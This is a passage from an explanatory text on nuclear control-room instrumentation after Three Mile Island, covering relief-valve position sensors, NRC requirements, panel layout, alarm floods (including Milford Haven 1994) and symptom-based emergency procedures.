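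According to the task force, the failure rate per opening was about the same for all three American designs, but relief valves opened anywhere from 0.4 to 4 times a year, depending on the plant. At a failure rate of 2.2 percent per opening, a plant at the top of this range would have a stuck valve about every 11 or 12 years on average, and a plant at the bottom less than once a century. Rosztoczy attributes the frequent openings at Babcock & Wilcox plants partly to their steam generators, which held so little water that the reactor responded quickly to any disturbance.

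### Two sensors and shared faults

A second sensor can reduce the remaining uncertainty, provided that it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. Let b be the chance that both sensors are wrong at once. The chance that both are right is then 1 − 2e + b, and

P(open, given two "closed" readings) = s·b / [s·b + (1 − s)(1 − 2e + b)].

If the sensors fail independently, b is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The chance that the valve is open after two "closed" readings then falls to about 0.0002 percent, or 1 in 480,000. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a fault that affects both, such as a bad power supply, that fault alone makes both wrong 0.1 percent of the time, and b rises to about 0.0011. The chance that the valve is open is then more than ten times as high, at about 0.002 percent.

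| Errors of the two sensors | Chance the valve is open if both read "closed" | Chance if both read "open" | Chance if they disagree |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 0.0002% | 99.5% | 2% |
| One-tenth shared | 0.002% | 95% | 2% |
| Entirely shared | 0.02% | 67% | They never disagree |

If the sensors share all their faults, the second adds no information, although two matching readings may make the crew more confident. The fourth column shows that when two equally reliable sensors disagree, their readings cancel out, and the chance of an open valve returns to the original 2 percent. Independent sensors would disagree after about one closing in fifty. The crew would at least know that a sensor had failed, and could shut the block valve as a precaution until somebody found out which.

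A designer can reduce shared faults by combining different kinds of sensor, such as a switch on the valve and an acoustic monitor on the pipe, and giving them separate cables and power supplies. Heat, vibration or a maintenance mistake could still affect both. At Fukushima Unit 1, the flood disabled nearly all the control-room indicators at once, regardless of how many sensors each one used.

The NRC staff applied the same reasoning to other valves. Some plants remove electric power from a valve so that no electrical fault can move it. The staff wanted such valves to have duplicate position indication in the main control room, designed so that no single failure could disable it. For the isolation valves on safety injection tanks, which hold water for cooling the core, the staff asked for an open-or-closed display and an independent alarm. A sensor on the valve triggers the alarm, so a fault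 in the display should not silence it.

### What American plants had to install

The task force allowed utilities to meet its requirement for relief and safety valves with either a reliable position detector or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe. According to NRC's *Task II.D*, the later action plan extended this requirement to every plant with an operating licence and every applicant for one. The requirement also covered boiling-water reactors, where the task force counted about 53 unintended releases of steam through faulty safety and relief valves, none of which had violated a safety limit.

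A valve position indicator helps only if the operators can act on what it shows. A plant that loses outside power will probably lose its normal feedwater too, which makes the relief valve likely to open. If neither the relief valve nor the block valve had emergency power, the operators could see that the relief valve had stuck open but could not isolate it. NRC's *Task II.G* records that plants therefore had to be able to run both valves from emergency power and to supply the pressurizer level gauge from equally dependable circuits.

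Even with a perfect indicator, an operator would have relied on the block valve to isolate a stuck relief valve. NRC's *Issue 70* describes a further requirement that block valves be able to close for this purpose. The Electric Power Research Institute tested relief valves extensively after the accident, but had done only limited tests of block valves by the time the NRC reviewed the issue.

Other new instruments addressed the second mistake at Three Mile Island, the belief that a high pressurizer level meant a full loop. The saturation-margin meter takes the measured pressure, finds the boiling point at that pressure, and subtracts the measured temperature:

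margin = boiling point at the measured pressure − coolant temperature.

For example, water at 300 °C has a margin of about 40 °C at normal pressure and none at half that pressure. The meter gives early warning of boiling, but once boiling has begun, the margin stays close to zero while the loop keeps losing water. The crew then needs other evidence of how much water is left.

In NUREG-0737, the NRC required plants to provide an "unambiguous, easy-to-interpret indication" of inadequate core cooling. To be unambiguous, the instruments had to detect the problem whether pumps were driving a mixture of steam and water through the core or still water was boiling away. Both had happened in turn at Three Mile Island. Unrelated events could not set off the indication. The instruments also had to warn operators before cooling became inadequate and remain useful until the core was completely uncovered.

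No single instrument could easily do all this, so the NRC suggested combinations. A water-level gauge might warn operators as the water fell towards the top of the core, and thermocouples (electrical temperature sensors) at the core exit could then show overheating. The thermocouples had to measure from 200 to 1,800 °F (93 to 982 °C), and operators had to be able to call up a map of the core and a record of temperatures over time. Because the two instruments rely on different physical effects, a fault that distorted one reading would be less likely to distort the other.

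The containment building needed instruments that would stay on scale in a severe accident. Pressure gauges had to reach three times the design pressure of a concrete containment, or four times that of a steel one. Hydrogen monitors had to measure concentrations up to 10 percent. The NRC would not accept pressure instruments that switched between scales to cover the range. An operator using one could read the pointer against the wrong scale.

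NUREG-0737 based its quality standards for all this equipment on Regulatory Guide 1.97, the NRC's guide to instruments for following the course of an accident. The guide set requirements for matters such as backup instruments, power supplies and the ability to survive accident conditions. It was still changing, so the NRC attached the relevant parts of a draft. The NRC issued the second revision in December 1980 and, according to its later record, planned to have all plants follow it.

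The NRC moved the deadline for additional core-cooling instruments from January 1981 to January 1982 because manufacturers were still developing some of the measuring methods and utilities had trouble obtaining equipment. It also relaxed the earthquake requirements for computers that displayed water level, provided that the display was available 99 percent of the time. The display could therefore be out of service for about 88 hours a year, during which the crew would have to rely on other instruments. Relaxing the requirements made computer screens practical, and the NRC thought crews might need a screen to understand some of the new level measurements properly.

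### The cost of more sensors

The display accounts for little of an indicator's cost. The NRC estimated that the equipment-status system would cost $644,500 per plant, of which only $10,000 was for alarms and indicators in the control room. The largest item, at $300,000, was electrical penetrations, the sealed openings that carry cables through the containment wall. A logic panel and installation labour cost $100,000 each, while 30 miles of cable cost only $9,500. These costs help explain the appeal of a command light, which needs no wiring to a sensor inside the containment.

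Each new sensor can also fail. If a control room has 100 position indicators and each is wrong 1 percent of the time, on average one will be wrong at any moment. If their faults are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37 percent. A second sensor on every valve would help the crew spot errors, but it would double the number of faulty sensors for technicians to find and repair.

The US Department of Energy's guidance on checking equipment, DOE (1993), warns that a valve-position light can be wrong because of a fault in the sensor, the signal transmission or the display, and that some such faults had gone unnoticed for a significant time. It recommends that staff verify a valve's position at the valve itself unless radiation or another hazard prevents it. Staff can do this for a feedwater valve in an accessible room, but not for a relief valve inside the containment while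 the reactor is running, so the designer has to rely more on a second, different kind of sensor for the relief valve.

Extra indicators take up operators' attention. Before installing displays and alarms for inadequate core cooling, utilities had to analyse how operators would use them in normal and abnormal conditions, how the new equipment fitted the procedures and training, and which other alarms would sound at the same time. Without that analysis, a plant could meet every requirement for sensors and still leave the crew with too many readings to compare.

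The money for an indicator could instead be spent on a better valve. Rosztoczy points out that the purchase order for the relief valve at Three Mile Island omitted the requirement that it close after passing water or a steam-water mixture, and the manufacturer later confirmed that the valve was not qualified to do so. He also argues that the block valve should have closed automatically, or else the crew should have had a position indicator built to the standard of safety equipment and enough time to act on it.

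The two remedies affect each other. If a better valve stuck in only 0.2 percent of closings, the plant would have a tenth as many leaks, a reduction no indicator could achieve. But with the same position sensor, an "open" reading would be correct only about 17 percent of the time, because false "open" readings would outnumber real failures by five to one. Indicators therefore have to become more reliable along with the equipment if operators are to keep believing their warnings.

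## Arranging panels and alarms

Even a reliable indicator is of little use if the operator cannot find or see it. Malone and colleagues surveyed the control room at Three Mile Island Unit 2 and calculated that a short operator at the front consoles could not see about 500 (26 percent) of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Operators had also made about 800 changes to the labels, presumably to fix difficulties in use, but without a common scheme. The 750 annunciators were neither grouped by system nor ranked by importance, so an operator could not judge how serious an alarm was from its position or appearance.

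### Rules for laying out a panel

The rules for laying out a panel follow from what operators do at it. If the steam generators are low on water, for example, an operator has to supply them with emergency feedwater. The operator must find the feedwater controls, choose the right pumps and valves, operate them, and check that water is flowing, all while following a written procedure.

Operators find controls more easily if the designer groups them by function and marks the groups. In a single block of 64 identical switches, an operator who reads the labels one by one will read an average of 32.5 to find the right one. If the switches are divided into eight titled groups of eight, the operator will read an average of 4.5 titles and then 4.5 labels, or nine in all. Experienced operators search much less than this because they remember where most switches are, but they still have to search for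 the ones they seldom use, many of which are for emergencies.

Within a group, the parts should follow the order in which the operator uses them or in which the water passes through them. For feedwater these orders largely agree, running from the storage tank through the pump and the valve to the steam generator. The designer can then draw the flow path on the panel as a line joining the controls, called a mimic. Seminara and colleagues examined a feedwater panel for three steam generators, two main pumps and three auxiliary pumps, and were struck most by the lack of any apparent relationship between its parts. On a panel with a mimic, an operator who traces the line from a running pump to the steam generator comes to the valve on the way. A mimic might have helped the operator at Three Mile Island who saw the emergency pumps running and missed the shut valves, although nobody can know whether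 he would have followed the line that far.

Safety equipment usually comes in duplicate sets called trains, labelled A and B. If train A is on the left of one panel, it should be on the left of every panel, so that a habit formed at one works at the next. Mirror-image boards in control rooms shared by two reactors reverse the layout between units, so habits don't carry over. Seminara and colleagues saw no easy fix. A utility could assign each operator permanently to one unit, but it would lose flexibility in staffing.

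Each display belongs beside the control that affects it, or at least within sight of it. An operator who has to walk away from a valve switch to read the flow may skip the check or get a wrong reading from a colleague. The control room of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was arranged fairly well in this respect. *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980), prepared by the owner's engineering company, GPU Service Corporation, with outside specialists, found that operators could usually see the relevant displays from the controls and that the annunciators were generally above the console section used to respond to them.

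The same review found that nearly all the switches for pumps and electrical circuit breakers had identical pistol-grip handles, often side by side. GPU's team recommended handles that looked and felt different, so that an operator reaching for a pump switch would notice if he grabbed a breaker switch instead.

Labels should use the same names as the procedures, or the operator has to translate while working. GPU's reviewers compared the panel labels with the procedures and the plant's piping diagrams, using the diagrams as the standard, and found mismatches. Procedures often identified a meter by its number, but the number usually was not on the meter.

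Long labels also slow a search by making the word that matters harder to find. Seminara and colleagues showed a row of meters whose labels all repeated the words for accumulator tank pressure or level. They proposed one large title for the tanks, smaller headings for pressure and level, and only "1A", "1B" and so on under the individual meters.

Units also need to match. GPU's team found tank levels shown in feet or percent, but flows into and out of the tanks shown in gallons a minute. An operator can't combine the two readings to work out how long a tank will last unless he knows how many gallons it holds. The team suggested putting a small plate reading "265,000 gal." beside the 100 percent mark on a percent gauge. If the tank is 60 percent full and losing 1,000 gallons a minute, the operator can then work out that it holds 159,000 gallons and will last about two hours and forty minutes.

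Colour is harder to get right because designers have used it to show both whether a valve is open and whether its position is normal. On many panels green meant that a valve was closed and red that it was open. Operators therefore saw a mixture of colours even when everything was in order, and had to remember which valves ought to be open. Seminara and colleagues preferred to show open and closed by shape, with a ring for one and a bar for the other, and to reserve green and red for normal and abnormal. A wrongly closed valve would then stand out as a red light among green ones. But a valve's normal position changes with the state of the plant. An emergency valve that is rightly closed at full power may have to be open ten minutes later. Unless the circuit allows for that, the colours will mislead operators just when they need them.

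These rules can conflict. A panel that follows the order of a normal start-up may scatter the controls needed in an emergency, and an operator may want a frequently used switch close at hand even though grouping by function would put it elsewhere. Designers therefore need to know which tasks matter most before applying the rules.

### The control-room review

After 1979, every American nuclear plant, running or under construction, had to undergo a detailed control-room design review. An early timetable called for simple corrections by September 1981 and the rest by April 1982. But the NRC's *Guidelines for Control Room Design Reviews* (1981), known as NUREG-0700, did not come out until September 1981. The guidelines covered planning, conducting the review, assessing and correcting faults, and reporting, and included detailed benchmarks for individual control-room features.

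Mallory and colleagues had tested a similar process at nine plants while writing their guide for the NRC. They wanted a mixed team because human-factors engineers could find the problems, but other engineers and operators also had to judge how much each problem mattered and whether a proposed correction would work in the plant.

The team analyses the operators' tasks to find out what information and controls each step requires. It interviews operators, then uses checklists and instruments to compare the room's labels, lighting, noise and reach with the guidelines. It also has operators walk through procedures at the panels or at a mock-up. These walk-throughs can reveal problems that a checklist would not reveal, such as two displays that an operator needs at once but cannot see together.

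GPU's review of Unit 1 shows how to make a walk-through informative. The team built a full-scale mock-up from enlarged photographs, because the work would have disrupted the real control room. Start-up and shutdown proceed slowly, so operators talked through the steps. For emergencies, a reviewer described symptoms at about the pace they would develop, without naming the accident, and the operators had to decide which procedure applied. Some exercises added a fire, an injured worker or misplaced radioactive material.

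The team records every departure from the guidelines as a "human engineering discrepancy" and ranks the discrepancies by how likely each is to cause an error and how that error could affect safety or reliability. Mallory and colleagues stressed that a departure did not by itself break any NRC rule, and that it was serious only if it could jeopardise a safety-related task. For each guideline, their guide listed the error that a violation might cause and possible corrections. Without ranking, a utility could spend its effort on the easiest faults, although ease of correction deserves some weight too. Reviewers at a plant in Louisiana marked low-priority faults that were easy to fix, so that the utility would correct them before receiving its operating licence.

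Checking a room against guidelines has a weakness. As Mallory and colleagues acknowledged in their second volume, nobody had developed the guidelines under the conditions of a working control room. Most came from military and aerospace practice. The guide left out only the plainly irrelevant ones, such as those on Arctic clothing, because its writers thought it better to include some useless guidelines than to omit an important one.

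The alternatives to guidelines also had weaknesses. Observing real operations gives the most valid evidence, but the same event rarely occurs twice under similar conditions. Simulator tests are repeatable but expensive, and they cannot fully reproduce the stress of an accident. Operators' opinions cost little to collect, but operators may never have handled a real emergency and often do not know that they have read the wrong meter. Mallory and colleagues therefore used guidelines to locate possible faults and left the decision about correcting them to later technical judgement.

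The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let utilities use substitutes for NUREG-0700, such as a survey programme drawn up by the owners of boiling-water reactors. It has since revised its guidelines to cover computer screens, while keeping those for analog displays and controls.

The review covered only the control room, but some important controls are elsewhere in the plant. Pacific Northwest Laboratory studied these local control stations for the NRC and found that most, if not all, had design faults that the same principles could correct. NUREG-0700 generally applied to them, but it lacked guidance on hand-operated valves and on places with extreme conditions. Leaving local stations out of the review mattered because someone may have shut the emergency feedwater valves at Three Mile Island from a control point outside the main room.

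### Paint and labels, or new panels

Seminara and colleagues divided the faults they found into those a utility could correct while the plant was running, those that needed a long shutdown, and those it could not correct in an existing room. The first group was large. Workers can paint borders around related controls, replace labels, fit differently shaped handles, and colour the normal, marginal and dangerous ranges on a gauge, all without touching the wiring. They can also fit covers or guard rails to switches that people knock by accident.

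| Fault | Surface change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Related controls are together but look unrelated | Border and group title | Little, if the grouping is sound |
| Labels are wordy and differ from the procedures | Short labels in the procedures' terms | Operators must learn the new names |
| Adjacent switches have identical handles | Different handles, or a guard | The wrong switch is still within reach |
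| A gauge is out of sight of its control | A label saying where to look | Somebody still has to go and read it |
| Two boards are mirror images | Each operator works on one unit only | Staffing is less flexible |

At Unit 1, GPU's reviewers concluded that virtually all the general faults could be corrected without replacing whole panels or moving many controls. GPU had an interest in that conclusion, because the review supported its testimony in a licensing hearing at which opponents had challenged the control room. But the reviewers also wrote that there was evidence the faults had contributed to operational mistakes. Unit 1 had started from a better layout than many plants, with controls already in logical groups. Painting a border around a group of controls can make a good grouping easier to see, but it only draws attention to a bad one.

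Rebuilding a panel can correct faults that paint cannot, such as a gauge in the wrong place, but it costs money and temporarily raises the risk of error. Operators who have reached left for a switch for ten years will keep doing so for a while after it has moved, especially when hurried. The new arrangement has to be enough of an improvement to justify that risk, as well as the retraining and changes to the simulator. For an existing plant, it therefore makes sense to make surface changes early and reserve rebuilding for serious faults that those changes leave in place. Seminara and colleagues thought both approaches would bring substantial improvement, but that neither could produce the best possible board, because that required attention to operators from the first concept onwards.

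Some designers began earlier. According to a review summary filed with the NRC, the owner of the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey settled the final layout of its panels in 1977 by analysing how operators would use them, before releasing them for manufacture. Later applicants for construction permits faced a stricter rule, under which they could not touch up a 1960s design.

NRC staff estimated what a design standard would be worth for plants still being designed. They assumed, with large uncertainty, that it would reduce operator error by 3 percent, and that changing drawings would cost only $100,000 per plant. For ten pressurized-water and five boiling-water reactors, each running for 30 years, the radiation dose avoided came to

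10 × 30 × 2.2 + 5 × 30 × 1.2 = 840 man-rem,

at a total cost of $1.39 million, or about $1,650 for each man-rem. The staff's estimate for fitting existing plants with equipment-status displays had been about $4,000. The two measures are different, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the common-sense view that a change on paper is cheaper than one in steel. The 3 percent was not a measurement, and neither the staff nor the reviewers had counted errors in the same control room before and after it was improved. The case for the review programme rests on the faults it found and the plausible errors they could cause.

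### Why one fault sets off many alarms

An annunciator goes off when one reading crosses one limit, whatever the cause, so a single failure can set off many alarms, all of them correct. When a main feedwater pump stops, for example, its own alarm sounds. The pressure downstream, the flow to the steam generators and their water levels then fall, and each sets off another alarm. The reactor shuts down and then the turbine, with alarms for both. If several sensors measure the same quantity and each has its own alarm, the failure sets off even more.

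Fixed limits add to the number of alarms. Engineers usually set alarms for a plant at power, when low steam flow indicates a problem. Operators expect low steam flow after a shutdown, but the alarm still sounds. GPU's reviewers praised the alarm panels at Three Mile Island Unit 1 for staying essentially dark in normal operation, which makes a new alarm easy to notice. Such panels may still light up all over when the reactor stops.

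A reading that hovers at its limit can set off repeated alarms when there is no fault. If it crosses the limit every ten seconds, the alarm will sound 60 times in ten minutes. Engineers prevent this with a deadband, a gap between the value that starts the alarm and the value that clears it, or with a short delay before the alarm sounds.

### Ranking, grouping and suppressing

Designers have several ways of reducing the burden, and with each of them an operator can lose information that turns out to matter.

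Ranking assigns each alarm a priority, usually based on the harm that could follow if nobody responds and the time left to prevent it. Operators can see or hear the difference and deal with the most urgent alarms first. But the rank reflects what an alarm usually means, so it can be too low in a particular accident. At Three Mile Island, the alarm for high water in the containment sump could have helped the crew recognise a leak. An engineer ranking that alarm on its own might reasonably have given it a low priority, since a sump can fill for harmless reasons.

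Grouping combines several conditions in one tile, such as "feedwater pump trouble" for low oil pressure, high temperature and vibration. Unit 1's designers relied on this approach. They gave operators enough information for an immediate response and left the detail to the plant computer or a colleague at a local panel. The unit had fewer than 350 main process alarms, while other units often had 700 to 1,000. Grouping adds a step before the operator knows what is wrong. Operators can also miss a second fault in the same group if the tile is already lit, so the tile should flash and sound again for each new condition.

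Suppression silences alarms that are expected or redundant. A simple form blocks alarms according to the plant's state, such as the low-steam-flow alarm while the reactor is shut down. A more elaborate form blocks alarms whose cause has already been detected, such as the alarm for low flow from a pump that has stopped.

Suppression carries the greatest danger, because an expected alarm may have an unexpected cause. The pipe beyond the relief valve at Three Mile Island was bound to be hot after the valve opened. A rule that suppressed the high-temperature alarm for that reason would have rested on the same mistaken reasoning as the crew's. A better rule would suppress the alarm for a few minutes, then restore it if the pipe had not begun to cool. Suppression logic also needs evidence of what has happened in the plant. If it blocks a low-flow alarm because somebody has ordered a pump to stop,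 it relies on a command signal, the same kind of signal that misled the crew about the relief valve.

Delays and automatic clearing can hide short events. The false signal that closed the steam valves at Davis-Besse in 1985 had cleared before the operators looked at the alarm tiles. Designers can keep an alarm lit until an operator acknowledges it, even if the reading has returned to normal. They can also add a "first-out" indication, which marks the earliest alarm in a group. The first alarm is often close to the original fault, although a slow sensor may make a consequence appear before its cause.

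Operators can also set an alarm aside by hand, a practice called shelving, when a faulty sensor keeps triggering it. The next shift may not know that an alarm has been shelved, so it should appear on a list and return automatically after a fixed time.

### How much an operator can read

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the crew can read and sort them. Suppose that 100 alarms reach one operator in ten minutes, and that he needs ten seconds for each, enough to find it, read it and decide whether it matters. He needs

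100 × 10 = 1,000 seconds,

but ten minutes contain only 600. If the alarms arrive at a steady rate, he will have dealt with 60 by the end of the ten minutes and have 40 waiting. He will finish the last of them nearly seven minutes after it arrived. Even this is optimistic, because he has done nothing except read. If five of the alarms each require a minute of work as well, the total rises to 1,300 seconds.

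A second operator halves the load only if the two divide the alarms evenly, with no overlap. Each would then spend 500 of the 600 seconds reading and would not see the half of the evidence that the other read.

Ranking the alarms can help a great deal in this example. If five of the hundred have high priority, the operator can read those in 50 seconds and leave the others for later. But if engineers have given 87 of them high priority, reading those takes 870 seconds, and the ranking barely helps. An alarm may seem to deserve high priority when an engineer considers it on its own, so somebody has to limit the number of high-priority alarms.

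### Milford Haven, 1994

The figure of 87 percent comes from the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire there and disturbed the process units. Staff shut down most of the units but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe there and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

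Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reported in 1997 that liquid had kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The vessel overfilled, and liquid passed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. There it filled a drum designed to catch small amounts of liquid, then entered a corroded outlet pipe, which broke.

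In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. Reading them at ten seconds each would have taken 23 minutes, even with the alarms split evenly between them. Of the unit's 2,040 alarms, 87 percent were high priority. The alarm for high liquid in the flare drum had sounded about 25 minutes before the explosion, but the operators missed it among the others.

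The alarm flood was one of several causes. The HSE also criticised the false valve indication, the lack of a screen showing the whole process, an earlier modification to the drum's pumping system, poor maintenance, and the decision to keep the unit running. The operators would have had a good chance of noticing the drum if there had been fewer alarms, and 25 minutes was probably enough time to stop the flow into the unit. They might have found the fault hours earlier if the outlet valve's indication had been correct.

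### Targets for alarm rates

After the explosion, the HSE commissioned Bransby and Jenkinson to examine alarms at British chemical plants and power stations and ask operators about them. Their survey, *The Management of Alarm Systems* (1998), informed EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. The International Society of Automation published an American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission based its worldwide standard, IEC 62682 (2014), largely on ISA-18.2.

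All three restrict alarms to conditions that require an operator's response. For every alarm, engineers should therefore be able to state the likely cause, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it. If there is nothing to do, the information belongs on a display or in a log. They also advise giving high priority to only about 5 percent of alarms, medium priority to 15 percent and low priority to the rest.

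| Situation | Alarms for one operator in ten minutes | Assessment | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Steady running, long-term average | About 1 | Very likely acceptable | All three |
| Steady running, long-term average | About 2 | The most that is manageable | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Steady running, long-term average | More than 10 | Very likely unacceptable | EEMUA 191 |
| After a major upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable | EEMUA 191 |
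| After a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with | EEMUA 191 |
| After a major upset | Over 100 | Excessive; operators likely to abandon the alarms | EEMUA 191 |

ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 treat more than ten alarms in ten minutes as the start of an alarm flood, and set a target of keeping less than 1 percent of ten-minute periods above that level.

These numbers rest mostly on industrial experience, including what operators told the survey, and on expert agreement, rather than on experiments showing that performance drops sharply above ten alarms. The order of magnitude is sensible, since ten alarms in ten minutes leave a minute for each, enough to read it and start a simple response. But a minute may be too short if the alarms concern unrelated faults, and more than enough if all ten obviously have the same cause. The targets also assume a single operator with his own section of a plant,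 while a reactor crew shares one set of panels.

An average alarm rate can also hide a burst of alarms during an accident. A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the target of one every ten minutes, even if 100 of them come at once. The 1 percent target allows about 525 of the year's 52,560 ten-minute periods, or nearly 88 hours, to exceed ten alarms, so a plant could meet it and still have a flood of alarms in every serious upset. To find out how many alarms an accident will set off, engineers have to run it on a simulator and count them.

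The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not set a numerical limit on alarms after Three Mile Island. It commissioned a study of control-room alarms, and its research office recommended further action, but the agency closed the issue without new requirements. It left plants to deal with alarms as part of the general control-room review.

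## Helping operators diagnose: overview displays and emergency procedures

Operators can misjudge what is happening in a plant even when their gauges are accurate, their panel is well arranged and the number of alarms is manageable. The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island was accurate and in plain view, but the crew drew the wrong conclusion from it. Most readings fit more than one cause, and operators often have only minutes to decide which is the right one. After 1979, American plants adopted a new overview screen to help operators identify the cause, and a new kind of emergency procedure that depended less on their identifying it correctly.

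### Why crews keep a wrong explanation

Operators interpret instruments according to what they expect. Once they have an explanation, they tend to check whether each new reading could fit it, and a single reading usually can. The Three Mile Island crew accounted for the hot drain pipe in this way.

Operators lose information when they judge each reading separately. Suppose a crew puts the chance of an open relief valve at 2 percent, then sees three independent readings, each three times as likely if the valve is open as if it is closed. The first raises the chance to about 6 percent, the second to 16 percent and the third to 36 percent, by which point it is well worth closing the block valve. A crew that finds an innocent explanation for each reading and returns to 2 percent each time will never see enough reason to close it.

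Simulator tests suggest that crews seldom correct a wrong diagnosis by themselves. *Application of Safety Parameter Display Evaluation Project to Design of W SPDS* (Woods, 1983) describes tests of two prototype overview displays in 1980 and 1981. Woods worked for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, which ran the tests for EPRI. Licensed operators undergoing retraining faced seven simulated accidents, according to Westinghouse's original report, *Evaluation of safety-parameter display concepts*.

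The crews had no trouble noticing the first failure, but they struggled later, when they made a mistake or something else broke. They misidentified the state of the plant in 12 cases and corrected none of these errors unaided. Someone outside the crew, generally the instructor, corrected five, and the other seven lasted until the test ended. Crews also made 12 errors in carrying out actions, and they corrected seven of these themselves. The counts leave out errors that crews corrected with the help of Westinghouse's own prototype, so recovery in the tests as a whole was somewhat more common than these figures suggest.

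The emergency procedures of 1979 made a wrong diagnosis more harmful. They were event-based, meaning that each dealt with a particular accident, such as a broken steam pipe, and the crew had to identify the accident to find the right instructions. A crew that chose the wrong procedure could carry out every step correctly and still make matters worse. Two failures at once might fit no procedure. Ten pieces of equipment that can each work or fail have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to write a procedure for each.

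The NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force therefore asked for a broader analysis of how accidents could develop. At Westinghouse, Hitchler, Sharp and colleagues (1980) used event trees to review the company's emergency instructions in *Transient and Accident Analysis*. Event trees are diagrams that branch wherever a piece of equipment might work or fail. Such a review can find gaps in the instructions, but operators still have to work out which branch an accident is following.

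### Procedures that begin with symptoms

With a symptom-based procedure, the crew responds to what the instruments show without first identifying the cause. The procedure protects a short list of critical safety functions needed to keep radioactive material contained. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) describes the system at an Alabama plant that followed guidelines from the owners of Westinghouse reactors, and ranks the six functions the system protects.

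| Rank | Function | What it requires | What the crew checks |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | The chain reaction stays stopped | Neutron power and how fast it is changing |
| 2 | Core cooling | Enough coolant reaches the fuel | Pressure; temperature at the core exit |
| 3 | Heat sink | The steam generators can take away the heat | Their pressure and water level; auxiliary feedwater flow |
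| 4 | Integrity | The primary loop does not break | Pressure; coolant temperature |
| 5 | Containment | The containment building holds | Its pressure, radiation and sump level |
| 6 | Inventory | The amount of coolant is within normal limits | Pressurizer level; temperature under the vessel's lid |

The ranking follows the physical barriers outward, from the fuel and its cladding to the primary loop to the containment building. Subcriticality comes first because a core still producing power can overwhelm the emergency cooling, and its heat also threatens the outer barriers. Inventory comes last because it covers only cases where the amount of water is above or below normal but still enough to cool the core. If there is too little, the problem falls under core cooling.

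For each function, operators work through a status tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a few readings. Every path ends in one of four colours. Green means the function is satisfied. Yellow means it is not fully satisfied, and operators may act. Orange means it is severely challenged and calls for prompt action, while red means it is in jeopardy and calls for immediate action. Every path that doesn't end in green leads to a numbered procedure for restoring the function.

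*Critical Safety Function Status Trees*, a set of unofficial study notes for the Salem plant in New Jersey, gives thresholds for core cooling and cites an examination question from 2020. (Salem uses purple in place of orange.) With the main coolant pumps off, a simplified tree built on those thresholds would give these results:

| Core exit above 700 °F (371 °C)? | Water in the vessel at or below 39 percent on its gauge? | Coolant safely below boiling? | Result |
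|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not asked | Red |
| Yes | No | Not asked | Orange |
| No | Yes | Not asked | Orange |
| No | No | No | Yellow |
| No | No | Yes | Green |

Suppose the core exit is at 600 °F, the vessel gauge reads 60 percent and the coolant is boiling. All three answers are no, so the result is yellow. If the level then falls to 35 percent, the result becomes orange, and if the core exit also passes 700 °F, it becomes red. The operator gets these results without having to decide whether the water is leaving through a valve, a cracked pipe or a steam generator.

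When several functions are in trouble, the crew deals with all the reds first, in the order of the list, then the oranges and then the yellows. If c is 1 for red, 2 for orange and 3 for yellow, and f is the function's place in the list, the place of any problem in the queue is

6(c − 1) + f.

A red for containment therefore ranks fifth and an orange for core cooling eighth, even though core cooling is the more important function. People who were not under pressure settled this order in advance, so the crew doesn't have to argue about it during an accident.

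Farley kept its event-based recovery procedures, which operators used to identify the accident, confirm that the automatic systems were working and bring the plant back to a stable state. The status trees were a last line of defence for combinations of failures that those procedures did not cover.

### The 1979 readings under both kinds of procedure

About four and a half minutes into the accident at Three Mile Island, pressure was low and falling while the pressurizer level was high and rising. A crew using event-based procedures looks for an accident that matches the readings. Here the pressure suggested a leak, but the level suggested too much water. No procedure described the two together, so the crew had to decide which reading to believe.

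With status trees, the same crew would have started with subcriticality, which would have been green because the reactor had shut down. Core cooling would have been close to yellow, since the water was about a minute from boiling. The heat-sink tree would probably have been red, because the steam generators had boiled dry and no feedwater was reaching them. The crew would have responded to that tree first, since it was the only red one, and in looking for the missing flow they might have found the two shut valves before Faust did.

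The high level falls under inventory, the lowest priority on the list. An operator might instead put the fear of a completely full system under integrity, because such a system is hard to keep at a safe pressure, but integrity also ranks below core cooling. In 1979 the crew gave the level priority over everything else.

The trees alone might not have kept the injection running. After five and a half minutes, the core-cooling tree would have been yellow, which leaves the decision to act with the operator. Later American procedures provide stronger protection by requiring a separate check before operators stop injection. The check includes the pressure trend. Frederick cut the flow while the pressure was falling, so he would have failed the check whatever he believed about the relief valve. If the crew had throttled the injection anyway, the core-cooling tree would have turned orange and then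 red after the last pumps stopped and the water level dropped, but by then there was little time left.

In this reconstruction, the crew has instruments it actually lacked, including a boiling-margin meter and a gauge on the reactor vessel. Without those instruments, new procedures would have helped much less.

### The safety parameter display

Checking six trees on instruments scattered around a large room takes time, so the safety parameter display puts the necessary readings on one screen. The NRC's *Human Factors Review Guidelines for the Safety Parameter Display System* (1984) compares it to the few basic instruments that show a pilot an aircraft's attitude and performance. The display had to cover five functions: control of the chain reaction, removal of heat from the core and primary loop, integrity of the loop, control of radioactivity, and conditions in the containment. Each utility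 chose which variables to display and had to justify in writing why they were sufficient for a wide range of accidents.

Designers could choose among several formats. A bar chart shows each variable as a column. A circular profile, or star, places the variables on spokes and joins their values. The resulting shape is regular in normal conditions and becomes distorted when a variable drifts. The guidelines also cover the Chernoff face, a cartoon face whose features change with the data.

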